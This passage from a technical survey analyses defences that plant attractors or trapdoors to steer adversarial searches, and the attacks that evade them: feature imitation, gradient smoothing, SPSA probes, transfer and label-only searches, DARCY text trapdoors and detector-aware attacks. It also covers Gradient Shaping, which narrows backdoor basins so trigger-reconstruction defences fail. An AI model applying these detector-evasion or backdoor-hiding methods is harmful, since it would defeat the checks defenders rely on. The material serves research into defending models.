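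Bryniarski and colleagues tested the defence more harshly than Shan and colleagues had planned for when they designed the repair. They assumed that the attacker has direct access to the detector, whereas random sampling relies on the attacker not knowing which neurons the detector will use. The attack might do somewhat worse if the defender drew a new sample for every input, but given the margin at 50% false positives, it would probably still succeed often.

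### Imitating clean images of the target class

A more general detector could still flag an altered image that avoids the trapdoor's signature if the image's features are unlike those of any real image. *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that gives the altered image the features of a real one.

To make the model answer "cat", the attacker averages the features of clean cat images and searches for a small change that moves the attacked image's features close to that average. In a preparation phase, the attacker also submits ordinary adversarial examples to the defended system and keeps those that the detector flags. The search moves away from the features of these examples. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

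‖g(x′) − c‖ − β · (average distance from g(x′) to the features of the flagged examples)

Here c is the average feature vector of clean images in the target class, and β weights the second term. A further constraint keeps g(x′) within the normal range of features for clean images of that class.

This approach avoids the conflict Carlini had to manage between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The network's last layer chooses a class from the features alone, so an image with the features of a typical cat will usually be classified as a cat. The same features make it look clean to the detector, so the attacker can pursue one goal instead of alternating between two.

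It also limits what the defender can do by changing the threshold. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% accepts 95% of clean images. If an attacked image has features like those of a typical clean image in the target class, no rule based on those features can reject it without also rejecting many clean images. The defender would have to examine something else, such as earlier layers or the pixels.

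The argument does not establish whether a small change to an image can produce such features. He and colleagues tested the attack on many configurations and variants of the trapdoor defence and found that it could circumvent them. Hiding the detector's parameters and the trapdoor patterns does not prevent the attack, because the attacker learns about the detector by querying it.

A similar method works on text. DARCY puts trapdoors in text classifiers to catch universal triggers, short sequences of words that cause errors when an attacker adds them to almost any input. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes an attack that estimates how the features of ordinary text are distributed and searches for triggers that do not match the trapdoors' signatures.

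### Separating the decoder from the classifier

An attacker with the weights can bypass the watermark design of Zhang and colleagues more directly, by deleting the decoder and attacking the classifier alone. They did not run this attack because they accept that it would leave the classifier undefended.

They proposed obfuscation, which merges the two networks so that an attacker cannot easily separate them. The classifier and the decoder share every layer except the last. Let s(x) be the output of the shared layers, and let A₀ and A₁ be the last-layer weights of the classifier and the decoder. Training alternates between two tasks:

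- The classifier learns to recognise ordinary images, and to put watermark patterns in an extra class of their own.
- The decoder learns to recognise watermark patterns, and to put ordinary images in an extra class of their own.

After training, the defender adds the two sets of weights and drops the extra class:

Z(x) = A₀s(x) + A₁s(x) = (A₀ + A₁)s(x)

The merged model gives the sum of the two outputs, but the attacker sees only the matrix A₀ + A₁. Any matrix can be written as a sum of two others in infinitely many ways, so the attacker cannot tell from the weights alone which split the defender used.

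However, the attacker may not need the exact split, because the shared layers are visible and only the last layer has to change. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-20 with 64 features before its last layer, so a new ten-class layer would have 650 parameters. An attacker could fit these to a modest set of labelled images and obtain a classifier with no watermark scores. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the original training data, but a similar collection of images might be enough. They did not test this attack, but they suspected that some method could undo the obfuscation, though they knew of none.

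#### The cost in detection

Obfuscation reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.9% to 98.3% on MNIST and from 90.0% to 89.1% on CIFAR-10, but it had a much larger effect on detection. The table compares undetected success rates for attackers who have the merged model but do not exploit the detector.

| Attack | MNIST, plain | MNIST, obfuscated | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
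| PGD | 0.0% | 24.4% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 34.7% | 1.9% | 38.5% |
| Untargeted momentum | 0.0% | 20.9% | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Targeted momentum | 0.0% | 4.6% | 10.4% | 20.9% |
| OptMargin | 11.8% | 21.8% | 18.1% | 29.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner L₂ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Undetected success rose for 15 of the 18 attacks on MNIST and for 14 on CIFAR-10, often by a large amount for attacks that had never passed the plain detector. Zhang and colleagues say that an extra check on the gap between the top two class scores would block DeepFool, which stops just across the decision boundary. But an attacker could defeat that check by going a little further past the boundary.

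Obfuscation may not account for all of the loss, because Zhang and colleagues also changed the decoder. The plain model used QIM, while the obfuscated model learned to imitate a spread-spectrum decoder. This change probably explains why, on MNIST, PGD fooled the plain classifier only 6.9% of the time but fooled the obfuscated one every time. The QIM decoder's fine ripples had stalled the search, and the spread-spectrum decoder has none.

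The training method may also have weakened the steering. The merged decoder learns to put ordinary images in the extra class, so it needs to respond to a watermark only when an image contains one. It does not need a steep slope at a clean image, where the attack begins. The trapdoor counterexample likewise showed that a pattern can work without the gradient leading to it. Obfuscation makes the components harder to separate, but the defender loses the plain decoder's known slope.

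### Smoothing the gradient

An attacker who cannot remove the decoder may be able to reduce its effect on the gradient. The attacker adds random noise to the current image many times, computes the gradient at each noisy image, and uses the average, in which the short ripples mostly cancel.

The two-coordinate example, with its steep ripple of −0.1 sin(100x₂) beside a classifier of slope 1, shows how strong the effect can be. If z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

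average of sin(ω(x + z)) = exp(−ω²σ²/2) · sin(ωx)

Averaging keeps the shape of the ripple but multiplies its height and slope by the exponential factor. With ω = 100 and σ = 0.03, the factor is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. The ripple's slope falls from 10 to about 0.11 while the classifier's slope stays at 1, so the cosine between the total gradient and the classifier's gradient rises from 0.10 to 0.994.

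A few noisy samples are not enough to get this benefit. The ripple's slope at one randomly shifted point has a typical size of about 7, so the average of 20 samples still has a random error of about 1.6, which is larger than the classifier's slope. The errors change at every step and partly cancel over a long search, but the attacker still needs more samples or more steps to overcome them.

#### The attack on plain and obfuscated models

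Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks based on PGD. The first averages the gradient over earlier steps, the second averages it over a few random points near the current image, and the third does both. All three change each pixel by an amount that depends on its gradient, whereas ordinary PGD uses a fixed amount, and they restart until they fool the classifier. The detector's false positive rate was 0.5%, and each result comes from 1,000 adversarial examples.

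| Averaging | MNIST, plain | MNIST, obfuscated | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over earlier steps | 17.6% | 36.6% | 22.5% | 44.3% |
| Over nearby points | 6.3% | 38.3% | 6.9% | 46.0% |
| Both | 20.7% | 39.2% | 24.3% | 46.2% |

On the plain CIFAR-10 model, the combined attack succeeded undetected against the whole defence 24.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for ordinary PGD at the same false positive rate. Averaging over earlier steps accounted for most of the improvement. Adding nearby points raised the undetected success rate by 1.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 examples. Averaging only over nearby points was much less effective, perhaps because it used too few samples to remove enough of the ripple.

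The obfuscated model did worse in every test, and the combined attack passed its detector 46.2% of the time on CIFAR-10. The three attacks succeeded almost equally often against it, so the averaging method made little difference there.

#### Attractors at several scales

A defender can resist smoothing by adding attractors whose slopes stay the same over longer distances. Suppose the two-coordinate example has a third coordinate with a wider ripple, 0.1 high with a frequency of 10 instead of 100. Its slope starts at 1, and the averaging that nearly erased the narrow ripple reduces it only to 0.96. The attacker's averaged gradient then points about equally toward the ordinary weakness and the bottom of the wide ripple, where the detector can find the mark.

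The attacker can also erase the wide ripple by increasing σ to 0.3, but the noise is then almost a third of the full intensity range. An average over such noisy images may reveal little about the classifier near the original image. This does not matter in the example, where the classifier is linear, but the gradient of a real network changes from place to place. A mixture of scales therefore forces the attacker to either leave some attractors in place or use a poor estimate of the classifier's gradient.

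However, the defender would have to make the wide ripple 1 unit high to give it a slope of 10, and a ripple that high would change the answer on many clean images.

In the QIM decoder, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about eight levels, would wipe out the slope of the fine pattern, which reverses every three levels. The slope of the wide pattern reverses only every 128 levels, so it would barely change for most pixels. Zhang and colleagues chose the widths by experiment, without a theory for picking them.

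They credit the mixture of scales for the plain model's better results against smoothing. The theory supports this for QIM, but the comparison with the obfuscated model does not isolate the cause. Smoothing should hardly affect the ideal spread-spectrum decoder, which is even wider than the wide QIM pattern because each pixel's slope leads to the same message value across the entire intensity range. The obfuscated model's weaker results may therefore come from its training, which does not ensure a steep slope on clean images. A QIM model with only the fine pattern would be a fairer comparison, as would a spread-spectrum model without obfuscation.

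### Access to the recovered labels

In another test, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker see the class that the defence recovers for a flagged image. The attacker then has to cause a wrong answer without being flagged, and can check whether each candidate image succeeds.

Undetected success against the plain CIFAR-10 model rose for nearly all the attacks:

| Attack on plain CIFAR-10 model | Without recovered labels | With recovered labels |
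|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Untargeted momentum | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Targeted momentum | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Universal perturbation | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| OptMargin | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L₂ | 0.3% | 10.4% |

Access to the labels helped most against images whose original class was hard for the defence to recover, such as those altered by targeted momentum attacks or by universal perturbations, which add the same change to every image. On MNIST, only OptMargin (18.1%) and the universal perturbation (14.1%) succeeded more than 3% of the time.

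The successful attacks also needed larger changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack's average L₂ distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.17 without the defence and 0.38 with it. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and PGD succeeded every time. But the perturbation budget was again about three times the usual one, and adversarial training protects a model mainly against changes of the size used in training.

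Labels give the attacker much less information than gradients. The attacker can use a label to accept or reject a candidate, but cannot get a useful gradient by backpropagating through a single class label. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the defender allows. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 40%.

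The decoder's scores would be far more useful to an attacker because they are differentiable. An attacker who obtained the detector's parameters could compute how each pixel affects the alarm and remove that direction from every step of the attack, as Carlini did with trapdoors. Zhang and colleagues listed this level of access among the possible threats but did not test it.

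## Attacks that do not compute the defended model's gradient

An attacker can avoid computing the defended model's gradient by estimating it from the model's outputs, searching with only the model's labels, or computing the attack on a different model. The first two methods still depend on the function that the defender altered, so they can lead to the same attractors. Using a different model helps only if that model has not learned the same attractors.

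### Estimating slopes with probes

In a symmetric difference, the attacker evaluates the function a distance h to each side of the current point and divides the change by 2h. For a ripple sin(kx), this gives

[sin(k(x + h)) − sin(k(x − h))] / 2h = k cos(kx) · sin(kh)/(kh)

The true slope is k cos(kx), so the slope estimated by probing is the true slope times sin(kh)/(kh). The table applies this to the earlier two-coordinate example, where k = 100 and the ripple's slope is ten times the classifier's.

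| Probe distance h | Factor sin(kh)/(kh) | Estimated ripple slope, with the classifier's slope as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 9.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 8.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.0314 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.045 | −0.22 | −2.2 |

Attacks that estimate the slope from short probes are steered almost as strongly as attacks that compute the gradient. At h = 0.0314 the two probes are exactly one period apart, so the ripple has the same height at both and the estimate contains only the classifier's slope. The steering returns with slightly longer probes. At h = 0.045 the ripple's estimated slope has the opposite sign and is twice the classifier's, so the search climbs to the ripple's crest instead of descending to its trough. A detector that checks for both extremes would catch this. The ripple's estimated slope stays below the classifier's only when h exceeds about 0.084.

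Wider attractors survive longer probes. A ripple with k = 10 keeps 98% of its slope at h = 0.0314. In the QIM decoder, the fine pattern repeats every six intensity levels, so probes of three levels each way cancel it. The wide pattern keeps the same slope for 128 levels, and those probes measure it exactly at most pixels. The squared distance in the spread-spectrum decoder offers no escape at any h, since

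[(x + h − m)² − (x − h − m)²] / 2h = 2(x − m)

which is the true slope.

SPSA needs only two evaluations whatever the size of the input, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, because it changes every value at once instead of probing them one by one. The estimate is

ĝ = v · [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h

where each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random. The price is noise, since every entry of ĝ also picks up the effects of all the other values. If the attacker averages n such estimates for an input with D values, the cosine between the average and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + D/n). For a CIFAR-10 image this is 0.02 with one estimate and 0.85 with 8,192.

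If each input value has its own ripple, SPSA multiplies every ripple's slope by the same factor, sin(kh)/(kh), because each value moves by exactly h. With Gaussian probes, the factor is exponential, as it is for smoothing attacks. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the more general point that an exact gradient describes an infinitely small region, while SPSA measures the change over a finite distance. They used SPSA to lower the accuracy of several published defences to near zero. A probe can step across small bumps that stop a gradient search, but a defence that steers has a consistent slope that the probe can measure.

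### Probe-based attacks on trapdoors and attractors

SPSA fooled the plain attractor model of Zhang and colleagues in 77.7% of attempts on CIFAR-10, but the detector flagged every successful attack, even at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Shan and colleagues detected between 93.8% and 100% of SPSA attacks on their trapdoored models. Neither study reports the probe distance, so the results show only that the defences can steer SPSA at some probe distances. Repeating the attack with longer probes would test the theory, under which detection should fall most on a model with only fine attractors.

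On the obfuscated attractor models, SPSA's undetected success rate was 0.5% for MNIST and zero for CIFAR-10, compared with 24.4% and 2.3% for PGD. The spread-spectrum calculation may explain why SPSA did not escape the attractors, but it does not explain why SPSA did worse than PGD, which uses exact gradients.

Researchers often run SPSA to check for gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that an attack without gradients should almost always do worse than one with them, so if it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. An adversarially trained network in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) passed this check. It kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and the two attacks reached similar losses on most images.

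By this test, the attractor defence masked gradients on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. PGD fooled the classifier more often than SPSA did on CIFAR-10 (94.6% against 77.7%) but less often on MNIST (6.9% against 21.1%). PGD's small number of steps does not explain the gap on MNIST, because BPDA, which here amounts to a 100-step PGD search, succeeded only 7.6% of the time.

However, the check cannot reveal steering, because it tests whether SPSA fools the classifier more often than PGD, and an attractor can draw both attacks to the same marked inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that some defences fool attacks that use no gradients, and gives randomised models as the most common example.

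### Searches that see only labels

A decision-based attack uses only the model's labels. It tries nearby inputs and moves to where the wrong label becomes more common. Zhang and colleagues call the share of nearby points that the model assigns to a class the local density.

Far from a decision boundary, all the neighbours have the same label, so the local density is flat and gives no direction. This probably explains why the density's measured pull toward attractors was weak on clean MNIST images. But decision-based attacks search mostly at the boundary, where about half the neighbours have the wrong label. The share of wrong labels rises fastest at right angles to the boundary, the same direction in which the correct class's margin falls fastest. An attacker near the boundary can therefore find the gradient's direction from labels alone, without seeing the gradient.

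In the two-coordinate example, the boundary is the wavy line x₁ = 1 − 0.1 sin(100x₂). If the attacker samples points much closer together than the waves, the share of wrong labels at the boundary point (1, 0) rises fastest along (1, 10), almost entirely in the ripple's direction, x₂. The shortest route from the origin to the wrong class ends at about (0.9, 0.016), where the boundary's x₁ is lowest. An attacker who wants the smallest change therefore has a reason to go where the mark is strongest.

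For this attacker, the ripple's height matters as well as its slope. The ripple in the example shortens the route by a tenth. If the defender cut the ripple's height to a tenth and made its frequency ten times higher, its slope would stay the same, but it would shorten the route by only a hundredth and would hardly affect a search that uses only labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with Sign-OPT, an untargeted attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. It tries small random changes of direction and uses one query for each to check whether the boundary is closer in the new direction. They attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, allowing 40,000 queries per image. With its false positive rate set to 0.5%, the detector caught 99.6% of the attacks on MNIST and 94.7% on CIFAR-10.

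Sign-OPT always finds some adversarial example, but its undetected success rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.3%, between PGD's 0.1% and the untargeted momentum attack's 13.7% at the same threshold. Searching without scores or gradients therefore did not keep Sign-OPT away from the attractors, though it avoided them somewhat more often than PGD did.

The attractors reduced the attack's average distortion on CIFAR-10 from 0.102 to 0.0925, as one would expect if ripples bring the boundary slightly closer. On MNIST, however, they increased it from 1.38 to 2.55. The decoder rarely changes the classifier's predictions, so closer adversarial examples probably still existed and the search failed to find them, much as PGD had failed on the same model.

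An attacker who could also see the detector's decision and the recovered label had to make larger changes, averaging 8.04 on MNIST and 0.251 on CIFAR-10. If these are L₂ distances, which Sign-OPT usually minimises, the MNIST figure corresponds to a typical change of 29% of the full intensity range at every pixel, which anyone would notice. The CIFAR-10 figure would correspond to about one intensity level out of 255, so the attack would still be invisible even though the defence more than doubled its size.

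### Substitute models that learn the trapdoor

Shan and colleagues tested transfer attacks from substitute models against traffic-sign classifiers that each had one trapdoor. The attacker builds the substitute by sending synthetic inputs to the defended model and training a local model on its outputs.

The substitutes inherited the trapdoor. The defended model detected more than 95% of the resulting attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, for all six attack methods. Shan and colleagues do not report how many of these attacks fooled the classifier, so the share that did so undetected is unknown.

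They explain that the substitute inherits the trapdoor because the attacker faces a dilemma. Adversarial examples transfer well only between models with similar decision boundaries, so the attacker has to query near the defended model's boundaries, where its outputs reflect the trapdoor. The method they used to train the substitute probably strengthens the effect, because it creates new queries by stepping along the substitute's gradients. Once the substitute has begun to learn the trapdoor, those steps lead toward the trapdoor and collect more examples of it.

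An attacker with labelled data can avoid this by training a substitute without querying the defended model. Shan and colleagues computed attacks on two kinds of trapdoor-free model. For one, they trained a defended model to unlearn its trapdoor, which reduced the trapdoor's success rate from 99% to about 2%. The detector then flagged only 7.42% of attacks computed on the cleaned traffic-sign model, barely more than the 5% of clean images it flags. These attacks therefore avoided the steering, but for every attack method and task, at most 6.7% of them produced the chosen class on the defended model.

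In the other version, the attacker had the original model from before the trapdoor was added, and transfer was at most 3%. Shan and colleagues conclude that the trapdoor had destroyed transferability and that attacks that rebuild the original model would therefore always fail.

### The missing baseline

Zhang and colleagues report very different results. They trained substitutes with the same architectures as their defended models, but on similar data. They replaced MNIST with USPS, another set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes. The table gives the share of attacks that transferred on CIFAR-10. The last column shows results for the defence with a second classifier added.

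| Attack | Goal | Undefended model | Obfuscated attractor model | With a second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Any wrong class | 76.1% | 73.3% | 12.6% |
| PGD | Any wrong class | 62.9% | 59.0% | 13.2% |
| Momentum | Any wrong class | 75.7% | 73.9% | 20.1% |
| DeepFool | Any wrong class | 25.1% | 25.3% | 10.3% |
| Momentum | Chosen class | 14.3% | 14.8% | 2.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L₂ | Chosen class | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
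| Elastic Net | Chosen class | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The 3% reported by Shan and colleagues and the 73.3% reported by Zhang and colleagues do not contradict each other, because the 3% counts only attacks that produced a chosen class and the 73.3% counts any error. This distinction matters a lot for the two momentum attacks, which had the same budget. Both succeeded every time on the undefended model when the attacker used that model's own gradients. When the attacks were transferred from a substitute model, the untargeted version succeeded 75.7% of the time and the targeted version 14.3%.

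Targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks transferred only 3% of the time even to a model with no defence. A low transfer rate to a trapdoored model is therefore no evidence that the trapdoor caused it. Shan and colleagues do not report the baseline needed to show that, which is how often the same targeted attacks transfer from one clean model to another.

The trapdoor may still have had some effect. Shan and colleagues measured a Carlini-Wagner transfer rate of zero on CIFAR-10, even though their source model had the same training data as the defended one, which should help transfer. Zhang and colleagues found a slightly higher rate, 3%, without a defence. But the studies used different attack settings, so comparing them does not isolate the trapdoor's effect. For example, Zhang and colleagues allowed their momentum attacks about three times the budget that Shan and colleagues allowed PGD.

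The attractor results also count against Shan and colleagues' explanation that learning trapdoor patterns changes a model too much for attacks to transfer. The obfuscated model had to learn watermark patterns with the same layers that recognise ordinary images, yet untargeted transfer by FGSM fell by less than three points. Shan and colleagues report no untargeted transfer attacks. An attacker who would accept any misclassification might do far better against a trapdoored model than the 3% they report, and the detector would have little to find, since nothing makes an attack computed on a clean model resemble the trapdoor.

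Uesato and colleagues warn that resisting one transfer attack does not mean a model is robust, because the attack's success depends on how similar the source model is to the defended model. They describe a defended model whose accuracy hardly changed under a transfer attack, although a direct attack could reduce it to zero.

### Why a chosen class transfers poorly

An untargeted attack transfers if the second model makes any mistake, but a targeted attack transfers only if that model predicts the attacker's chosen class. Suppose 60% of attacks fool the second model and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other classes. It would then predict the chosen class in 6.7% of attacks with ten classes, 1.4% with the 43 traffic signs, and 0.05% with the 1,283 faces. Real errors are not spread evenly, but the low targeted transfer on the larger tasks of Shan and colleagues can be explained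 without a trapdoor.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) treats an attack as drawing images from the overlap of two distributions, one covering images that the source model assigns to the target class and the other covering images close enough to the original. If a second classifier rarely assigns images in that overlap to the target class, the attack does not transfer to it. Allowing images further from the original widens the overlap. This improved transfer in the paper's experiments, though transfer remained relatively low.

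Transfer also depends on how far an adversarial example lies past the substitute's boundary. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack stop soon after crossing it, so their examples can fail on a model with a slightly different boundary. The momentum attacks need not stop so soon, and in the table they transferred three to five times as often as the minimal attack with the same goal.

Transfer also improves when an attack ignores the details of a single model's gradient. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many transfer attacks on the same 1,000 photographs, with a budget of 16/255. Repeated sign steps computed on a ResNet-50 fooled that model 99.6% of the time, but fooled a different network, VGG-16, only 36.5% of the time. Adding momentum raised the figure for VGG-16 to 57.9%. EMI-FGSM, which also averages gradients at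 several points along the previous step's direction, reached 84.7%. Averaging over several points also weakens the effect of attractors, so an attacker who wants transfer already has reason to use the methods that work best against defences based on them.

Wang and colleagues gave untargeted attacks ten steps and targeted ones 300, which reflects how much harder it is to make a chosen class transfer. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) tries to prove when it will. It considers generated images containing a "carrier", an added element that may be unrelated to the target class, partly related, or typical of it. For a classifier m drawn at random from a population Q, the targeted transfer probability is

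T = Pr( m assigns the image to class t )

The proof assumes that an ideal classifier gives class t a larger lead when the carrier is more closely related to t. It also assumes that the leads real classifiers give t differ from the ideal lead by at most B on average. If the ideal lead is γ > 0, Markov's inequality gives T ≥ 1 − B/γ, where T is the fraction of classifiers that give the chosen answer. With B = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, T is at least 80%.

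The conclusion follows largely from the assumptions, since a carrier that leads an ideal classifier to predict the target class will naturally lead other good classifiers to predict it too. A larger γ raises the guaranteed minimum, not necessarily T itself. The result also concerns new image content, not an invisible change within a small budget. Such an attack is still awkward for a steering defence because it doesn't use the defended model's gradient and so need not carry any mark. The remaining question would be whether the model's answer is wrong.

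### Adding a second classifier

Zhang and colleagues accept that attractors offer little protection against transfer attacks, so they add an adversarially trained classifier to the detector and flag any input on which it disagrees with the main model. A transferred attack then succeeds only if it leads both classifiers to the same wrong class. This reduced FGSM's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 73.3% to 12.6%, and no transfer attack exceeded 20.1%.

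An adversarially trained network suits this role because attacks computed on ordinary networks affect it less. Wang and colleagues found that replacing plain sign steps with EMI-FGSM raised the error rate of VGG-16 by 48 percentage points, but raised an adversarially trained model's by only about four, from 39.7% to 43.6%.

The improvement comes from the second classifier, not from steering. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same check on a model without attractors, where it might work equally well. The attacker's obvious response is to train an adversarially hardened substitute as well and look for an image that fools both. Attacks on several models at once are one of the six categories in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

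The check may also raise many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues expect few, because both classifiers are accurate on clean images, but they give no figure. Their obfuscated CIFAR-10 model classified 89.1% of clean images correctly, and the hardened CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected averaged 87.49%. Two classifiers with these accuracies must disagree on at least 1.6% of clean images, even if their errors overlap as much as possible. If the errors were independent, they would disagree on about 21%.

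## The same effect in other searches that follow input gradients

The searches described so far are for a change that makes a classifier mislabel one image. People also follow input gradients to find a phrase that fools a text classifier on almost any sentence, a trigger that someone hid in a model, or a picture of someone in a model's training photographs. Planted or reshaped gradients can redirect these searches too. Whether a redirected search fails depends on what the searcher wanted from it.

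### Trapdoor words in text classifiers

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, used trapdoors against universal triggers. The attacker looks for a short phrase S that makes the model choose class t for almost any sentence, by minimising

−Σ log F(S ⊕ x)ₜ, over sentences x from other classes

Here ⊕ joins the phrase to the sentence, and F(·)ₜ is the probability the model assigns to class t. Each word enters the network as a vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. Words cannot change by small amounts, so the attacker uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a whole word. Replacing a word with vector e by one with vector e′ changes the loss by about (e′ − e) · ∇ₑL. The attacker ranks possible replacements by this estimate, tries the top candidates, keeps the best and repeats. Two-word phrases found this way cut one classifier's accuracy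 on film reviews to between 0.2% and 2.8%.

To defend a class, the owner chooses trapdoor words, adds them to training sentences from other classes, and labels the results as the defended class. Le and colleagues pick words that move sentences far from the typical features of the other classes. Their detector is a small network that takes the classifier's last layer as input, because a simple check for the trapdoor words would miss attacks that end up with a similar word instead.

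Against attackers who did not know about the trapdoors, the detector had an AUC of about 0.99 in most tests. But self-attack did about as well on three of the four datasets without any trapdoors. In self-attack, the model's owner runs the universal trigger search several times and trains a detector on the phrases it finds. So high detection does not show that the trapdoors steered the search. An ordinary text classifier may have so few strong triggers that the owner can find them before an attacker does.

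The trapdoors mattered more when attackers ignored the 20 most promising candidates at each step, which leads the search away from the strongest shortcuts. The table gives detection rates for classifiers based on BERT. The three detectors had almost equal false positive rates on each dataset.

| Dataset | False positive rate | One trapdoor per class | Five trapdoors per class | Self-attack, no trapdoors |
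|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | about 4% | 50.7% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| Subjectivity | about 6% | 41.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Sentiment Treebank | about 2% | 1.6% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| AG News | 0.1% | 40.7% | 94.0% | 84.0% |

A single trapdoor was easy to avoid. Detection with five trapdoors was 6 to 10 points better than with self-attack on three datasets, and worse on the fourth.

Le and colleagues also tested attackers who knew that the model contained trapdoors. These attackers ran the ordinary search ten times, treated the resulting phrases as likely trapdoors, trained their own imitation of the detector, and looked for a phrase that the imitation would not flag. With one trapdoor per class, detection fell almost to zero. With more than five, it was about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it was above 98%. The search kept ending at the same few trapdoors even from random starting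 phrases, so the attackers never learned about the others. This protection depends on the search exploring poorly, and an attacker who excluded each phrase already found and searched again might uncover more trapdoors.

Attackers who had the detector could add its output to their objective, and detection then fell sharply no matter how many trapdoors the model contained. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* describes an attack that imitates the features of ordinary text, which is another reason not to read the 98% figure as general robustness.

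### Basin width and the search for a hidden trigger

In *Gradient Shaping*, the defender runs the search and the attacker reshapes the gradient. The defender has received a model that may contain a backdoor and tries to reconstruct the trigger by minimising

Σ ℓ(t, f((1 − m)x + mδ)) + λ‖m‖₁

over the mask m and the pattern δ. The first term rewards a pattern that turns images x into class t. The second rewards a small mask. If an unusually small pattern is enough for some class, the defender suspects a backdoor.

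Gradient descent is more likely to find the trigger when the basin around it is wide. Suppose the loss along a line from 0 to 1 is flat except for a V-shaped dip that extends a distance r on each side of its lowest point. A search that starts on the flat part has no slope to follow. With r = 0.1, a random start lands in the dip 20% of the time, so 14 starts give a 95% chance that at least one does. With r = 0.01, a random start lands there only 2% of the time, and the defender needs 149 starts for the same chance.

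Narrowing the dip also makes large steps fail. The slope inside the dip is 1/r, so a step of η times the gradient has length η/r. If that length exceeds the dip's width of 2r, the step leaves the dip from any starting point inside it. The search therefore fails when η > 2r², which is 0.02 for the wide dip and 0.0002 for the narrow one. Making the dip ten times narrower therefore requires an η a hundred times smaller. Sign steps only need to be ten times shorter, because their length doesn't depend on the slope.

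Random starts alone cannot explain why trigger reconstruction often works. A colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 values, and a basin that covers a fifth of each value's range fills only 0.2²⁷ of the space, or about one part in 10¹⁹, so the loss surface must slope toward the trigger from much further away. *Gradient Shaping* attributes this to how networks usually learn backdoors, which still work when the trigger is quite distorted.

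#### Making the basin narrower

The attack adds some images to the training data that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, and others that carry the trigger with random noise added but keep their correct label. The network has to learn that only the exact trigger works, not a slightly altered one. One noisy image for every ten ordinary poisoned ones was enough.

This steepens the slope because the probability of the chosen class has to change over a shorter distance. If that probability is near 1 at one image and near 0 at another a distance d away, the slope somewhere between them is at least about 1/d. For the 27-value patch, a trigger that changes each value by 0.5 is 2.6 from the clean image, which requires a slope of at least about 0.38. Noise of typical size 0.1 per value puts images with different labels about 0.52 apart, which requires a slope of at least about 1.9.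 The paper proves a similar result for the steepest local slope, but it does not derive how narrow the basin becomes.

The evidence linking width to detection comes from two experiments on CIFAR-10. Across ten kinds of backdoor, the amount of distortion a trigger tolerated accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well Neural Cleanse detected the model, but those backdoors also differed in other ways. The second experiment is more informative because it kept the same backdoor and varied only the noise. Less noise gave a narrower basin and worse detection.

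For a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the reshaping lowered Neural Cleanse's AUC from 0.80 to 0.55, where 0.5 is random guessing. The AUC of two other reconstruction methods also fell, from 0.84 to 0.56 for TABOR and from 0.85 to 0.60 for K-arm. A fourth method, Pixel, fell only from 0.92 to 0.80, so the attack did not defeat every search. For some other backdoors, AUC fell by only about 0.05. The study compared at most 24 backdoored models of each kind with 24 clean ones, so differences that small could be due to chance.

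The failed searches still found patterns, but these overlapped the real triggers by less than 20% and fooled clean models almost as often as backdoored ones. The defender had found ordinary weaknesses, which are enough for an attacker who only wants a misclassification but don't help a defender find and remove the planted trigger. When researchers trained a patch-backdoored model to ignore the pattern that TABOR had reconstructed, the real trigger's success rate changed by 97.5 points before the reshaping and by only 1.5 points after it.

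The paper also tested the defender with smaller steps and three optimisers, including one that uses the curvature of the loss. With a learning rate at least ten times below the usual range, Neural Cleanse's AUC was still about 0.55. Overshooting is therefore probably not the only obstacle, though smaller steps also cover less distance unless the defender takes more of them. Averaging the gradient over random noise helps attackers escape narrow attractors, but it would not help much here because it smooths away the kind of narrow feature the defender is looking for. In the one-dimensional example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make the narrow dip about ten times wider but only 0.04 deep.

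### Misleading the reconstruction of private faces

In model inversion against a face-recognition model, the attacker chooses an identity and searches for a realistic face that the model assigns to that person. An image generator G, usually trained on public faces, turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and the attacker adjusts z. By the chain rule, the gradient is

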